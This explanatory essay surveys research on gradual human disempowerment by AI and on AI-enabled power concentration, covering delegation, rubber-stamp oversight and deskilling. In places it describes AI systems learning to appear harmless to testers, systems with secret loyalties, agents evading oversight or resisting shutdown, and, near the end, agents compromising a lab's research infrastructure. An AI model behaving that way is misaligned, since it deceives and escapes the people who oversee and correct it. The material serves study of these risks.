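# Loss of human agency to AI systems and a few leaders as a route to catastrophe

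## What losing human agency means, and how it differs from a sudden takeover

Loss of human agency to AI means that people no longer have a real say over the decisions that shape their lives, because either AI systems or the few people who control them make those decisions. Some AI safety researchers regard this as a possible route to permanent catastrophe. The field has mostly discussed a sudden takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own seize control within a short time. The newer worry is that companies, governments and individuals could gradually hand one task after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until human wishes make little difference to what happens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

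### Formal authority and real influence

Human agency is people's real ability to influence decisions that shape their lives and their society. People can lose this ability while keeping the formal right to decide. For example, suppose a housing officer has to allocate forty vacant flats among two thousand applicants. Software scores and ranks the applications and drafts the letters, and the officer reads the top of the list and signs. She is legally the decision-maker and may reorder the list whenever she likes. But whether she has any influence depends on whether she can see what the score leaves out, has time to look at applicant number 300, and will have her manager's support if she departs from the ranking and the case goes badly. It also depends on whether anyone in the office still knows how to allocate flats without the software. If none of these conditions is met, the same families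 will get the flats whichever officer signs the letters.

Delegation alone does not take agency away. Agency depends on whether the outcome would have changed had the person, on reflection, wanted a different one. An officer who checks a sample of the files and regularly overturns the AI system's ranking has handed over only clerical work.

The same gap can open at the top of a government. In an influential essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how this could happen. As armies, police forces and ministries automate, control over them comes to depend on a complicated system, and leaders may one day discover that their authority is only nominal. Generals issue an order and nothing happens, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way. Voters could end up in a similar position. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation,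 the researcher Rose Hadshar imagined a country where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, investment and what information everyone sees.

### When power for AI means less power for people

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales shows that it takes an argument to get from AI systems gaining power to people losing it. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is the capacity to get someone to act as they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power-over always has a victim, but someone can gain power-to without making anyone else worse off. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the cure also leaves other people able to do more. The usual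 reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, a thesis called instrumental convergence. This thesis is about power-to, so inferring human disempowerment directly from it confuses the two kinds of power.

What people stand to lose also varies. Bales uses "domination" for subjection to illegitimate power, "incapacitation" for the loss of the means to build a decent daily life, such as food, shelter and social ties, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. One can occur without the others. In one of his examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society here, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humanity is then almost completely disenfranchised, even though daily life is fine.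 This disempowerment is relative, because people stay well off but lose their share of influence. Disempowerment is absolute when people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

Bales defines disenfranchisement for the species as a whole, so humanity would not count as disenfranchised if one dictator ruled the world through obedient machines. A human would still be in control, even though almost everyone alive would have lost their say. An account of human agency therefore has to cover how many people have influence, as well as whether any human does.

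Bales argues that whether powerful AI systems would disempower people depends heavily on the scope of their goals. A system meant only to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would gain nothing from controlling civilisation, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, might take resources that people need or suppress even minor human interference. Systems that set out to rule people would also have to fall within a middle range of ability, strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Even then, trade might serve their goals better than force, since people could retaliate, including by using other AI systems. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible under the strong assumptions of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but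 he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

Bales's doubts weigh more heavily against a takeover than against gradual disempowerment, because he assumes that AI systems seek power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together crowd people out, as locusts can strip an area of vegetation though each eats little. Gradual disempowerment is largely that case. Its defenders don't need to show that AI systems would have unbounded goals, but they do need to show that institutions built by people and still formally accountable to them would stop serving them.

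### Existential catastrophe without extinction

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential while people survive. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), covers both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". So a world of healthy and well-fed people could qualify if they had permanently lost most of what they might have achieved.

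Permanent disempowerment could be a catastrophe because people who cannot influence decisions cannot correct mistakes. Survivors of a cruel government or a ruinous war still have some chance of doing better later. If people lose their influence for good, they cannot change the world's course, even if they later want something different and perhaps wiser. Bales points out that disempowerment also makes extinction more likely, because one safeguard against extinction is that many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

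Christiano gave one reason the loss might be permanent in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined 100 billion AI workers to whom people have delegated the world's work. By then people have no other way of getting things done, and the system as a whole is much more powerful than they are and could stop them from reversing course. He added that nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose a reversal. This thought experiment describes a very late stage, so it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to turn back earlier.

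Not every such outcome would necessarily be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* grants that some versions could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day knowingly leave the future to AI successors it considers worthy. It also describes versions that few would defend, in which systems without conscious experience replace people, or fierce competition between digital agents destroys most of the future's value. Whether a loss of control is catastrophic therefore depends on what happens afterwards and on whether people chose the handover or slid into it.

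Toby Ord, another leading writer on existential risk, seems to exclude slow cases by definition. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Whether slow cases meet this definition matters little, because a slow loss of control also passes a point after which nobody can undo it, even if nobody recognises that point at the time, and people who live afterwards are no better off because it happened slowly.

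### Who ends up with power, and how

Most of the scenarios can be sorted by whether AI systems or a few people end up with power, and by whether someone seized that power on purpose or it shifted to them gradually without a plan.

| | Deliberate seizure | Unplanned drift |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems end up with power | Sudden takeover by AI systems with goals of their own | Gradual disempowerment, as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state |
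| A few people end up with power | A coup in which a leader relies on loyal AI systems instead of human supporters | Wealth and control over information collect around the owners of AI, while elections continue |

Whether anyone intends a loss of agency is a separate question from how fast it happens. A leader can deliberately dismantle a democracy over many years. If competing companies released extremely persuasive AI systems, most people might quite quickly lose the ability to tell what is going on, without anyone having planned it.

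An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup closely resemble each other. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state, for example with an AI workforce loyal only to the head of an institution, or with systems whose loyalties are secret. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, an online survey of the field, cites Davidson's comparison of the two threats. In a takeover, superhuman AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not do what the people it answers to intend, and it seizes power for itself. In a coup, the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it.

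Hadshar also distinguishes outcomes by how many actors end up in control. Power concentration leaves most power with a small number of actors, while in a power shift many actors still hold power but none of them is human. A takeover or a gradual disempowerment could end either way, with one dominant AI system or with millions of competing ones. To distinguish rule by people from rule by AI, it is clearer to use "power concentration" only for rule by a very small number of people, and "power shift to AI" for any transfer of power from people to AI systems, however many there are.

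Real cases would probably combine a deliberate plan with gradual drift. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes an invented scenario in which the US government places all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. When the president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies, the council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other members get to read. The executives could seize the council but have no need to. They are carrying out a plan, but the other members, who still formally make the decisions, experience it as drift.

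Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for calling a concentration of power extreme: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich company meets at most the first condition. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, so they have less formal influence to lose.

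Researchers have not agreed on this scheme or any other. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* that some see no meaningful difference between human and AI takeover and regard both as forms of power concentration. Some worry only about rule by one person or a handful, while others also worry about thousands of people holding unchecked power. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some are thinking of company executives and others of heads of state.

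### How the idea developed

Kasirzadeh traces the fear of machines being in charge to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and then to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener in the mid-twentieth century. Bostrom later developed the idea more systematically, focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In a 2019 essay, Christiano said he thought things would probably not go wrong in the way usually pictured, with a malicious system surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everyone.

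He told the story in two parts. In the part he called "going out with a whimper", machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can discover what will get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. As AI improves, the gap between what people can measure and what they care about widens. For example, police forces raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a time people notice and fix the rules, but eventually the fixes become too complex for human reasoning and need automated trial and error too. A state that slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so thoughtful observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

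In the other part, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce systems that seek influence. They are hard to weed out because performing well in training helps them gain influence, and a tester who rewards systems for seeming harmless teaches them to seem harmless. Once society depends on them heavily enough, a war or a cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures from which people cannot recover. In this scenario, a gradual loss of control creates the conditions for a sudden takeover. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, and if AI progressed fast enough, he would expect something closer to the traditional picture.

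Kasirzadeh generalized the contrast between fast and slow routes. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its potential. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. These disruptions include harms such as disinformation, surveillance and job loss, which many researchers had classed as "social" risks, separate from existential ones. Gradual disempowerment differs from the accumulative route because it doesn't require a collapse. Banks, ministries and supply chains might run better than ever but no longer serve people.

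Assumptions about alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what the people it answers to intend, also changed over these years. Christiano described what would follow if efforts at alignment failed. Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could lose influence even if AI systems never conspired against them, because institutions have served human interests only as long as they needed human participation. Writers on power concentration often assume that alignment succeeds and see this as part of the danger, because soldiers can refuse an order and officials can delay it, whereas a perfectly obedient AI system would do neither. The field remains small, and 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. But researchers have begun to attach numbers to their scenarios, as in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026).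 The idea of gradual disempowerment reached a general audience in October 2026 through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

CBS News observed that by then large technology companies were releasing new AI assistants almost daily. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently acted maliciously and in ways beyond human understanding. It also cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which had judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A sudden takeover would require those abilities. Gradual disempowerment requires much less, mainly that employers, officials and customers prefer an AI system to a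 person.

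## Why institutions serve people, and what changes when they no longer need them

An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI system usually wants to save money, not to weaken the clerk's influence over society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's influence would still shrink, because companies and governments would lose their main reason to serve them. The argument has five premises and a conclusion. It applies the term "aligned" to institutions as well as AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

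1. Economies, states and cultures now give people broadly what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by supplying the work and thought that the systems need.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
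4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough from human wishes, and especially if they drift together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

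The team later published the argument at a machine learning conference as a position paper, *Position* (2025). Position papers defend a view and need not report an experiment. The third premise is conditional. Whether AI will replace people in most of the economy and government depends on further technical progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that their defenders assume this progress will continue uninterrupted.

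The conclusion is also stronger than the premises. Premises 3 to 5 cover only what may happen once institutions stop needing people. To expect the drift to go far, we need a reason to think something will keep pushing institutions in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will, because decision-makers who refuse to replace people with AI eventually lose their place to those who are willing to.

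### Explicit and implicit influence

People use explicit influence deliberately, as when they vote, go on strike or boycott a shop. Implicit influence comes from institutions needing people's work, taxes and consent, and nobody has to exercise it on purpose. A government that needs engineers has a reason to pay for schools even if no parent asks for them. A factory owner who needs the same welders back on Monday has a reason to keep the workshop air breathable.

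Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more than explicit influence, because explicit influence often depends on it. Suppose a city's tram drivers go on strike. They can win because the trams stop, people can't get to work and the transport authority has to negotiate. If the trams drive themselves, the drivers can still legally strike, but the trams keep running. A boycott, too, hurts a company only if the company needs the boycotters' money. Voting is less dependent on implicit influence, since a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Even so, a government that loses an election gives up office partly because officials and soldiers could refuse to work for it if it stayed.

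Implicit influence is easy to overlook because, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, "we have never seen its absence". Every army, tax office and newspaper in history has needed people to run it, even under the worst tyrannies. Historians can get some idea of what elections contribute by comparing countries that hold them with countries that don't, but they can't make a similar comparison here because no country has ever been able to do without people. So the effect could be large without anyone having noticed it, and there is very little direct evidence of its size. The real cases closest to such a country are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue.

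### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In a comment on the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett used the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the industrial revolution, as a historical example of relative disempowerment. A landed family could live more comfortably than its ancestors had, with railways and better medicine, while factory owners and ordinary voters gained more say over the country. Barnett observed that people generally don't regard this loss of influence as bad, and he has argued that a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity could be good from an impartial ethical point of view.

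The comparison shows that losing relative power doesn't always ruin those who lose it. But the aristocrats lost theirs to other people, who used it to improve their own lives. If humanity as a whole lost power to AI systems, no other group of humans would gain. Whether anyone would gain depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and on what they would do with the power.

Absolute disempowerment could happen without anyone wishing people harm. In a dry region, for example, companies run by AI might bid against households for land, water and electricity. If a company could always earn more from a megawatt than a family could pay for it, prices would rise until the residents couldn't afford to cool their homes or water their crops. They would have no jobs through which to catch up, and the government would depend on taxes from the companies.

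If people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, they could also end up worse off in absolute terms. A small share of a vastly richer economy could easily feed and house everyone, and people with little influence may live very well for as long as the state protects their property or pays them an income. But they would have little means of stopping the state from ending that support. The danger therefore depends less on how small their share becomes than on whether they can keep it.

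### How the economy, culture and the state affect one another

People usually rely on one institution to correct another. When companies mistreat workers, for example, voters ask the government to step in. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons this could stop working.

The state and the economy have power over each other, and that power can serve human values or work against them. A legislature can send inspectors into mines and factories, and mine owners can spend their profits on persuading the legislature to withdraw the inspectors. Strong links between the state and the economy help people only while at least one of the two is working for them.

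Using one system to correct another can also weaken the first. Suppose wages collapse and the government replaces them with payments funded by a tax on AI companies. The payments are meant to protect people from changes in the economy, but they make families depend on the government for their rent. The government now has more to do, and it is less independent of the companies because it relies on them for revenue. In an online reply to a critic, Kulveit called the state in such a world "a more load-bearing component of the system".

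The critic was Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, he answered that people's incomes already depend on the state to enforce property rights. He also suggested avoiding yearly payments by having the state tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then depend less on the state, because no government would need to renew their income each year, but they would still need courts and police willing to defend their claims against much richer owners.

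Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems. A bank, a ministry and a film studio can each save money and time by replacing people with AI, and each has rivals that will do so if it doesn't. In an ordinary recession the economy fails, but the state and most of social life keep working and can help repair it. If all three systems stop needing people at about the same time, people may find that none of them can help.

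Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which companies use their profits to lobby for laws that increase those profits. Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims handlers with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the money lobbying for a law that would let software reject claims no human has read. It tells legislators that foreign insurers already work this way and are taking business from the country. Legislators want growth and tax revenue, so they agree. Insurers that still pay people to review claims must then automate or lose customers to cheaper rivals. Profits rise across the industry, which can then spend more on lobbying for the next change in the law. The dismissed handlers have less money to give to a campaign against that change, and they can no longer strike.

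Everyone in this loop acts from ordinary motives. The loop continues only if the companies gain more influence than they lose in each round, which isn't guaranteed. A scandal over a rejected claim could turn legislators against the insurers, or a court could strike the rule down. Even well-funded lobbying often fails. The loop shows how losses could build on each other, but it doesn't show how often they would.

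### Do institutions treat people well because they need them?

The argument depends most on the idea, in premises 2 and 3, that people are treated well mainly because institutions need them. If institutions have other reasons to treat people well, those reasons might survive automation. The main other possible reasons are rights that courts enforce, norms that officials would be ashamed to break, moral concern for others, and elections.

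Many states spend large sums on people who will never work again, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Moral concern or rights could explain this spending. But a state that depends on voters and workers also has reason to fund pensions, because pensioners vote and have working children, and current workers want to know that the state will look after them when they are old. Pensions therefore don't show which explanation is right.

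People who are needed are not always treated well. Plantation owners depended completely on the work of enslaved people and treated them with great cruelty. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, and violence can prevent them from doing so. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the economist Leander Heldring describes early governments as diverse, with some fostering order and prosperity. He also notes that governments expropriate their own citizens and sometimes carry out repression and even genocide. All early governments depended on human labour, so dependence alone can't explain why some were so much better than others. Differences in law, norms and political institutions are more likely explanations.

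Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states which needed people have seized their property, revoked their rights and murdered them. They claim only that people in such states still had some influence, and that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this reading, dependence on people sets a minimum for how well institutions must treat them in the long run, and rights, norms and elections help explain how far above that minimum a society stands.

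This weaker premise is easier to defend, but it supports less. Removing a lower limit makes a terrible outcome possible, but the outcome becomes probable only if competition is strong enough to wear away the other protections. A later essay, *Human empowerment in an AI society*, treats competition as probably the most central cause of disempowerment. When rivals leave an organisation no slack, it must give up values that cost money or lose to others that have done so, and the essay concludes that "Escaping requires better coordination, not better morals." If this is right, moral concern protects people only where institutions have slack, and a rich country with no dangerous enemies could have a great deal. The essay acknowledges that its framework rests largely on intuition, so it can't show how many institutions would be under that much pressure.

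Elections are the most serious rival explanation for why institutions serve people, because they don't depend on anyone's kindness. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they could lose their force. Public outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. People then lose the skill to do the work themselves and can't challenge what the AI systems do. They keep the right to vote and formal authority, but automated processes that are indifferent to them hold the actual power. Each step is believable as a tendency, but the paper also calls the result irreversible. A country could interrupt the sequence, for example by making officials practise doing the work without AI.

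Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example of power that remains formally but is no longer real. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that have collected customs since roughly the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in these taxes and could use the money, but the present king has almost no say, although the tax authority still bears his title. In the same discussion, a commenter objected that kings lost their power through force and the threat of it, rather than through gradual drift. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and revolutions followed in America and France. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. By this analogy, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is close to the usual picture of a takeover.

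Persuasion played some part too. One comment noted that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. Another pointed out that medieval kings had been useful to the nobles for settling disputes, and that this justification disappeared once kings tried to rule absolutely. The second point fits the idea that people keep power while others need them. But most of the history suggests that those who are losing power notice and fight back, which would give the public a chance to resist.

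### Would aligned AI be enough?

None of the five premises requires an AI system to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that wider pressures could cause humanity to lose control even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. For example, a hospital's managers may ask their AI system to cut the wage bill because a rival hospital has done so. If the system does what they ask, it will find ways to manage with fewer nurses, and the nurses will lose their bargaining power.

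Davidson accepted that this could happen to most people, but doubted that it would happen to everyone. By his account, a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment worked, they would have truthful, superintelligent AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them do it. So he expected power to become concentrated, with the people at the top still in charge. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

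Kulveit replied that this misunderstands who controls large organisations. In his view, the person nominally in charge of a state or a corporation often serves it more than they control it, and its AI systems will serve the organisation. If a government's AI is aligned with the state in general, the humans in office will end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is aligned with the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

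Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned with the state would neglect the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's two options aren't the only ones. Civil servants today answer to ministers within limits that courts and legislatures set, and a government could try to place AI systems under similar limits. Its success would depend on whether judges and legislators could still understand the systems well enough to enforce those limits.

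Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said the argument holds if AI merely "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. It would fail if AI carried out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, so far as their wishes agreed. An AI system that reliably did this would disempower people only if they would have chosen it on reflection. But this is almost true by definition, and nobody knows how to build such a system.

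One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* wrote that current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient. Another disagreed and pointed to corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility would help a great deal if people noticed they were gradually losing power and wanted to stop it, but it would help less if companies that corrected their systems lost business to companies that did not.

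Davidson also tried to build the best case for disempowerment in a world that had solved alignment. In this scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer to hear that they are right, and governments want systems that justify their rivalry with other countries. Eventually the companies deceive themselves about what they are selling, and the few people who insist on the truth control less than one per cent of the world's wealth. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, which might make it truthful elsewhere, and companies could use honest systems internally even if they sold flattering ones.

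He was more open to a version in which AI systems don't seek power but remain somewhat misaligned. People would hand them tasks to keep up with competitors, and the systems would gradually divert resources to things of no human value. But he doubted that this partial misalignment would last. Millions of AI researchers working at more than a hundred times human speed would either solve alignment or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would bring back the danger of a takeover. He acknowledged, though, that alignment might get harder as AI systems became more capable and their work more complex, so that even this much research would not catch up.

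Davidson found the mechanism much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose their influence while those who own or control AI kept theirs. The people in control would only have to let markets, competition and cultural change take their course, without anyone staging a coup.

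## How decisions pass from people to AI systems in companies and public offices

Organisations seldom hand a whole decision to an AI system at once. A system usually begins by helping with paperwork, and staff let it do more as they come to trust it or run short of time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes automation as a range from none through partial to full. Partial automation matters most for human agency, because a person still takes part in the decision but may no longer affect it.

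### The stages of delegation

Take a bank that lends to small businesses. Its lending decisions could pass to an AI system in five stages.

| What the AI system does | What the loan officer still controls | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Informs: gathers and summarises the facts | Which questions to ask, how to weigh the answers, and the decision | Direct contact with the evidence |
| Ranks the applications | The choice among those she reads | Much of her say over which applications get attention |
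| Drafts the decision and the reasons for it | The final wording and result | The habit of reaching her own answer first |
| Decides, subject to her approval | A veto | The initiative, since she now only reacts |
| Decides alone | Nothing in the single case; managers still set the rules and can inspect the results | Any part in the decision before it takes effect |

In the first stage, the loan officer reads a summary of a bakery's accounts instead of the accounts themselves. If the summary omits that the bakery's largest customer pays late every winter, she won't know to ask about it. In the second, the system ranks eighty applications and she has time to read only the top twenty, so the other sixty businesses go without loans although nobody has refused them. In the third, the system drafts her decisions, and signing a refusal is much easier than spending an hour rewriting it. By the fourth,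 she sees a list of verdicts and can only accept or reject each one.

A later stage doesn't always mean less human control. Suppose the bank lets its system decide alone on loans under £5,000, but its managers audit a sample each month and change the criteria when they find a problem. These managers have more influence over lending than an officer who approves every loan without reading it. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece by the company executive Tony Bader, describes the same gap between formal authority and real influence in the work of recruiters and procurement directors. It doesn't measure how common the gap is.

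### Why approval can become empty

A person's approval is meaningless if the outcome would be the same whoever gave it. The simplest cause is having too many decisions to check. An officer who has to approve 600 decisions in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each. If the system is wrong once in 200 cases, about three of the day's decisions will be wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 597. After hours of correct results, she learns to see checking as a waste of effort. In an August 2026 position paper, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that repeated requests to approve an AI agent's actions may lead users to pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills that supervision requires.

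AI systems can also act too quickly for people to reverse their decisions. A retailer's system might move stock between warehouses every few minutes. By the time a manager understood one transfer, the lorries would have left and later transfers would depend on it, so reversing it would do more damage than letting it stand. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour in general to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Reviewers already feel some of this pressure. Hale (2026), in *AI is helping coders save time*, reports that faster code from AI is bad news for the people who review it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output.

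Sometimes the reviewer has enough time but not enough knowledge. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which summarizes three years of research on companies' use of AI, found that companies were using it to combine what experts in several fields might say, so that one person could take on a project. This lets one employee do more, but an engineer who uses AI for a project's legal, accounting and chemistry work can check only the engineering.

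The number of people able to check AI's work may also shrink. Junior staff often learn to judge hard cases by doing many easy ones, which AI takes over first. Bader asks who will be the experienced decision-maker in five years if juniors no longer do this work. Kulveit and colleagues add that the damage can begin before the technology arrives. If a hospital expects software to read scans within a few years, it has less reason to train radiologists now, and students have less reason to apply. The resulting shortage makes the software more necessary. A firm has little incentive to prevent this, because a rival can hire the employees it pays to train. In his newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes economists who want governments to treat the training of human verifiers as a public good.

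Fear of blame also encourages managers to defer to AI systems. A manager who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain herself, whereas if she follows it and it is wrong, she has done what everyone else did. Bader writes that "human oversight becomes ceremonial" where staff must defend every departure from a recommendation.

### Deference and loss of skill

Experiments show that capable people follow wrong advice from AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment with 758 management consultants. One part used a business problem chosen because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tended to get it wrong. Consultants who worked with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. The unaided group's results showed that consultants had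 the skill to solve the problem, but many who used GPT-4 accepted a plausible wrong answer. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but as models make fewer errors, reviewers get less practice in catching the ones that remain.

Evidence about lasting loss of skill is thinner. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced a system to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months and would be less able to notice when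 the AI missed something.

A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that reviewers are simply deferring to an AI system. Suppose the system is right in 97% of cases and a reviewer working alone would be right in 90%. If she always overruled it when they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 90%. She improves accuracy only when she has information the system lacks or can recognise the kind of case it handles badly. To check whether reviewers rarely overrule the system out of good judgement or inattention, an organisation can plant known errors among the decisions and count how many they catch.

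Supervising AI does not have to dull people's judgement either. *How is this time different?*, a paper from the MIT project, draws on older research about people and automated machines. It recommends designing jobs so that employees keep learning, helping them match their trust to the system's reliability, and keeping their mental workload manageable. A loan officer with forty difficult cases a day and a colleague to discuss them with could become better at judging loans.

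### Using AI, relying on it and being unable to overrule it

Figures about AI at work often combine three conditions that affect human agency differently. An organisation uses AI when a system contributes to its work. It relies on AI when it could no longer do the work acceptably without the system. It has lost the power to overrule AI when people who want a different result can't get one. A payroll department may rely completely on its software and still correct a wrong payslip in five minutes. But a council that has just bought a system for scoring benefit claims may be unable to change a bad rule if only the supplier can alter it, even though the staff still remember how to assess claims by hand.

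Most available figures measure how much AI is used, rather than how much control people keep. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the code. In October, the technology news site Decrypt reported a figure that comes closer to measuring control, from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. People there still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code.

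The 88% is an upper limit on the share of those changes that people meaningfully influenced. It counts an engineer who redesigned a component, and it may also count one who typed a short instruction and accepted the result. It also does not show how often people rejected what the AI produced. In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could therefore be setting much of the pace even though people are involved in most changes.

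OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in the company's research division worked fewer total hours than the human staff before June 2026, but by mid-August worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output, and people still decided which research to pursue and whether to release a system. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported new OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help but failed 75% of one type of complex coding task.

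OpenAI's account also contains a small sign of reliance on AI agents. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers got answers faster, and the team's members gained time for other work. But if the agents became unavailable or gave bad advice, fewer colleagues would have recent practice solving these problems.

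OpenAI could still overrule its agents. In July, after staff discovered that agents had compromised the research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. An organisation that can do this despite considerable disruption to its own work retains real control, at least as long as someone notices the problem and the managers agree on what to do.

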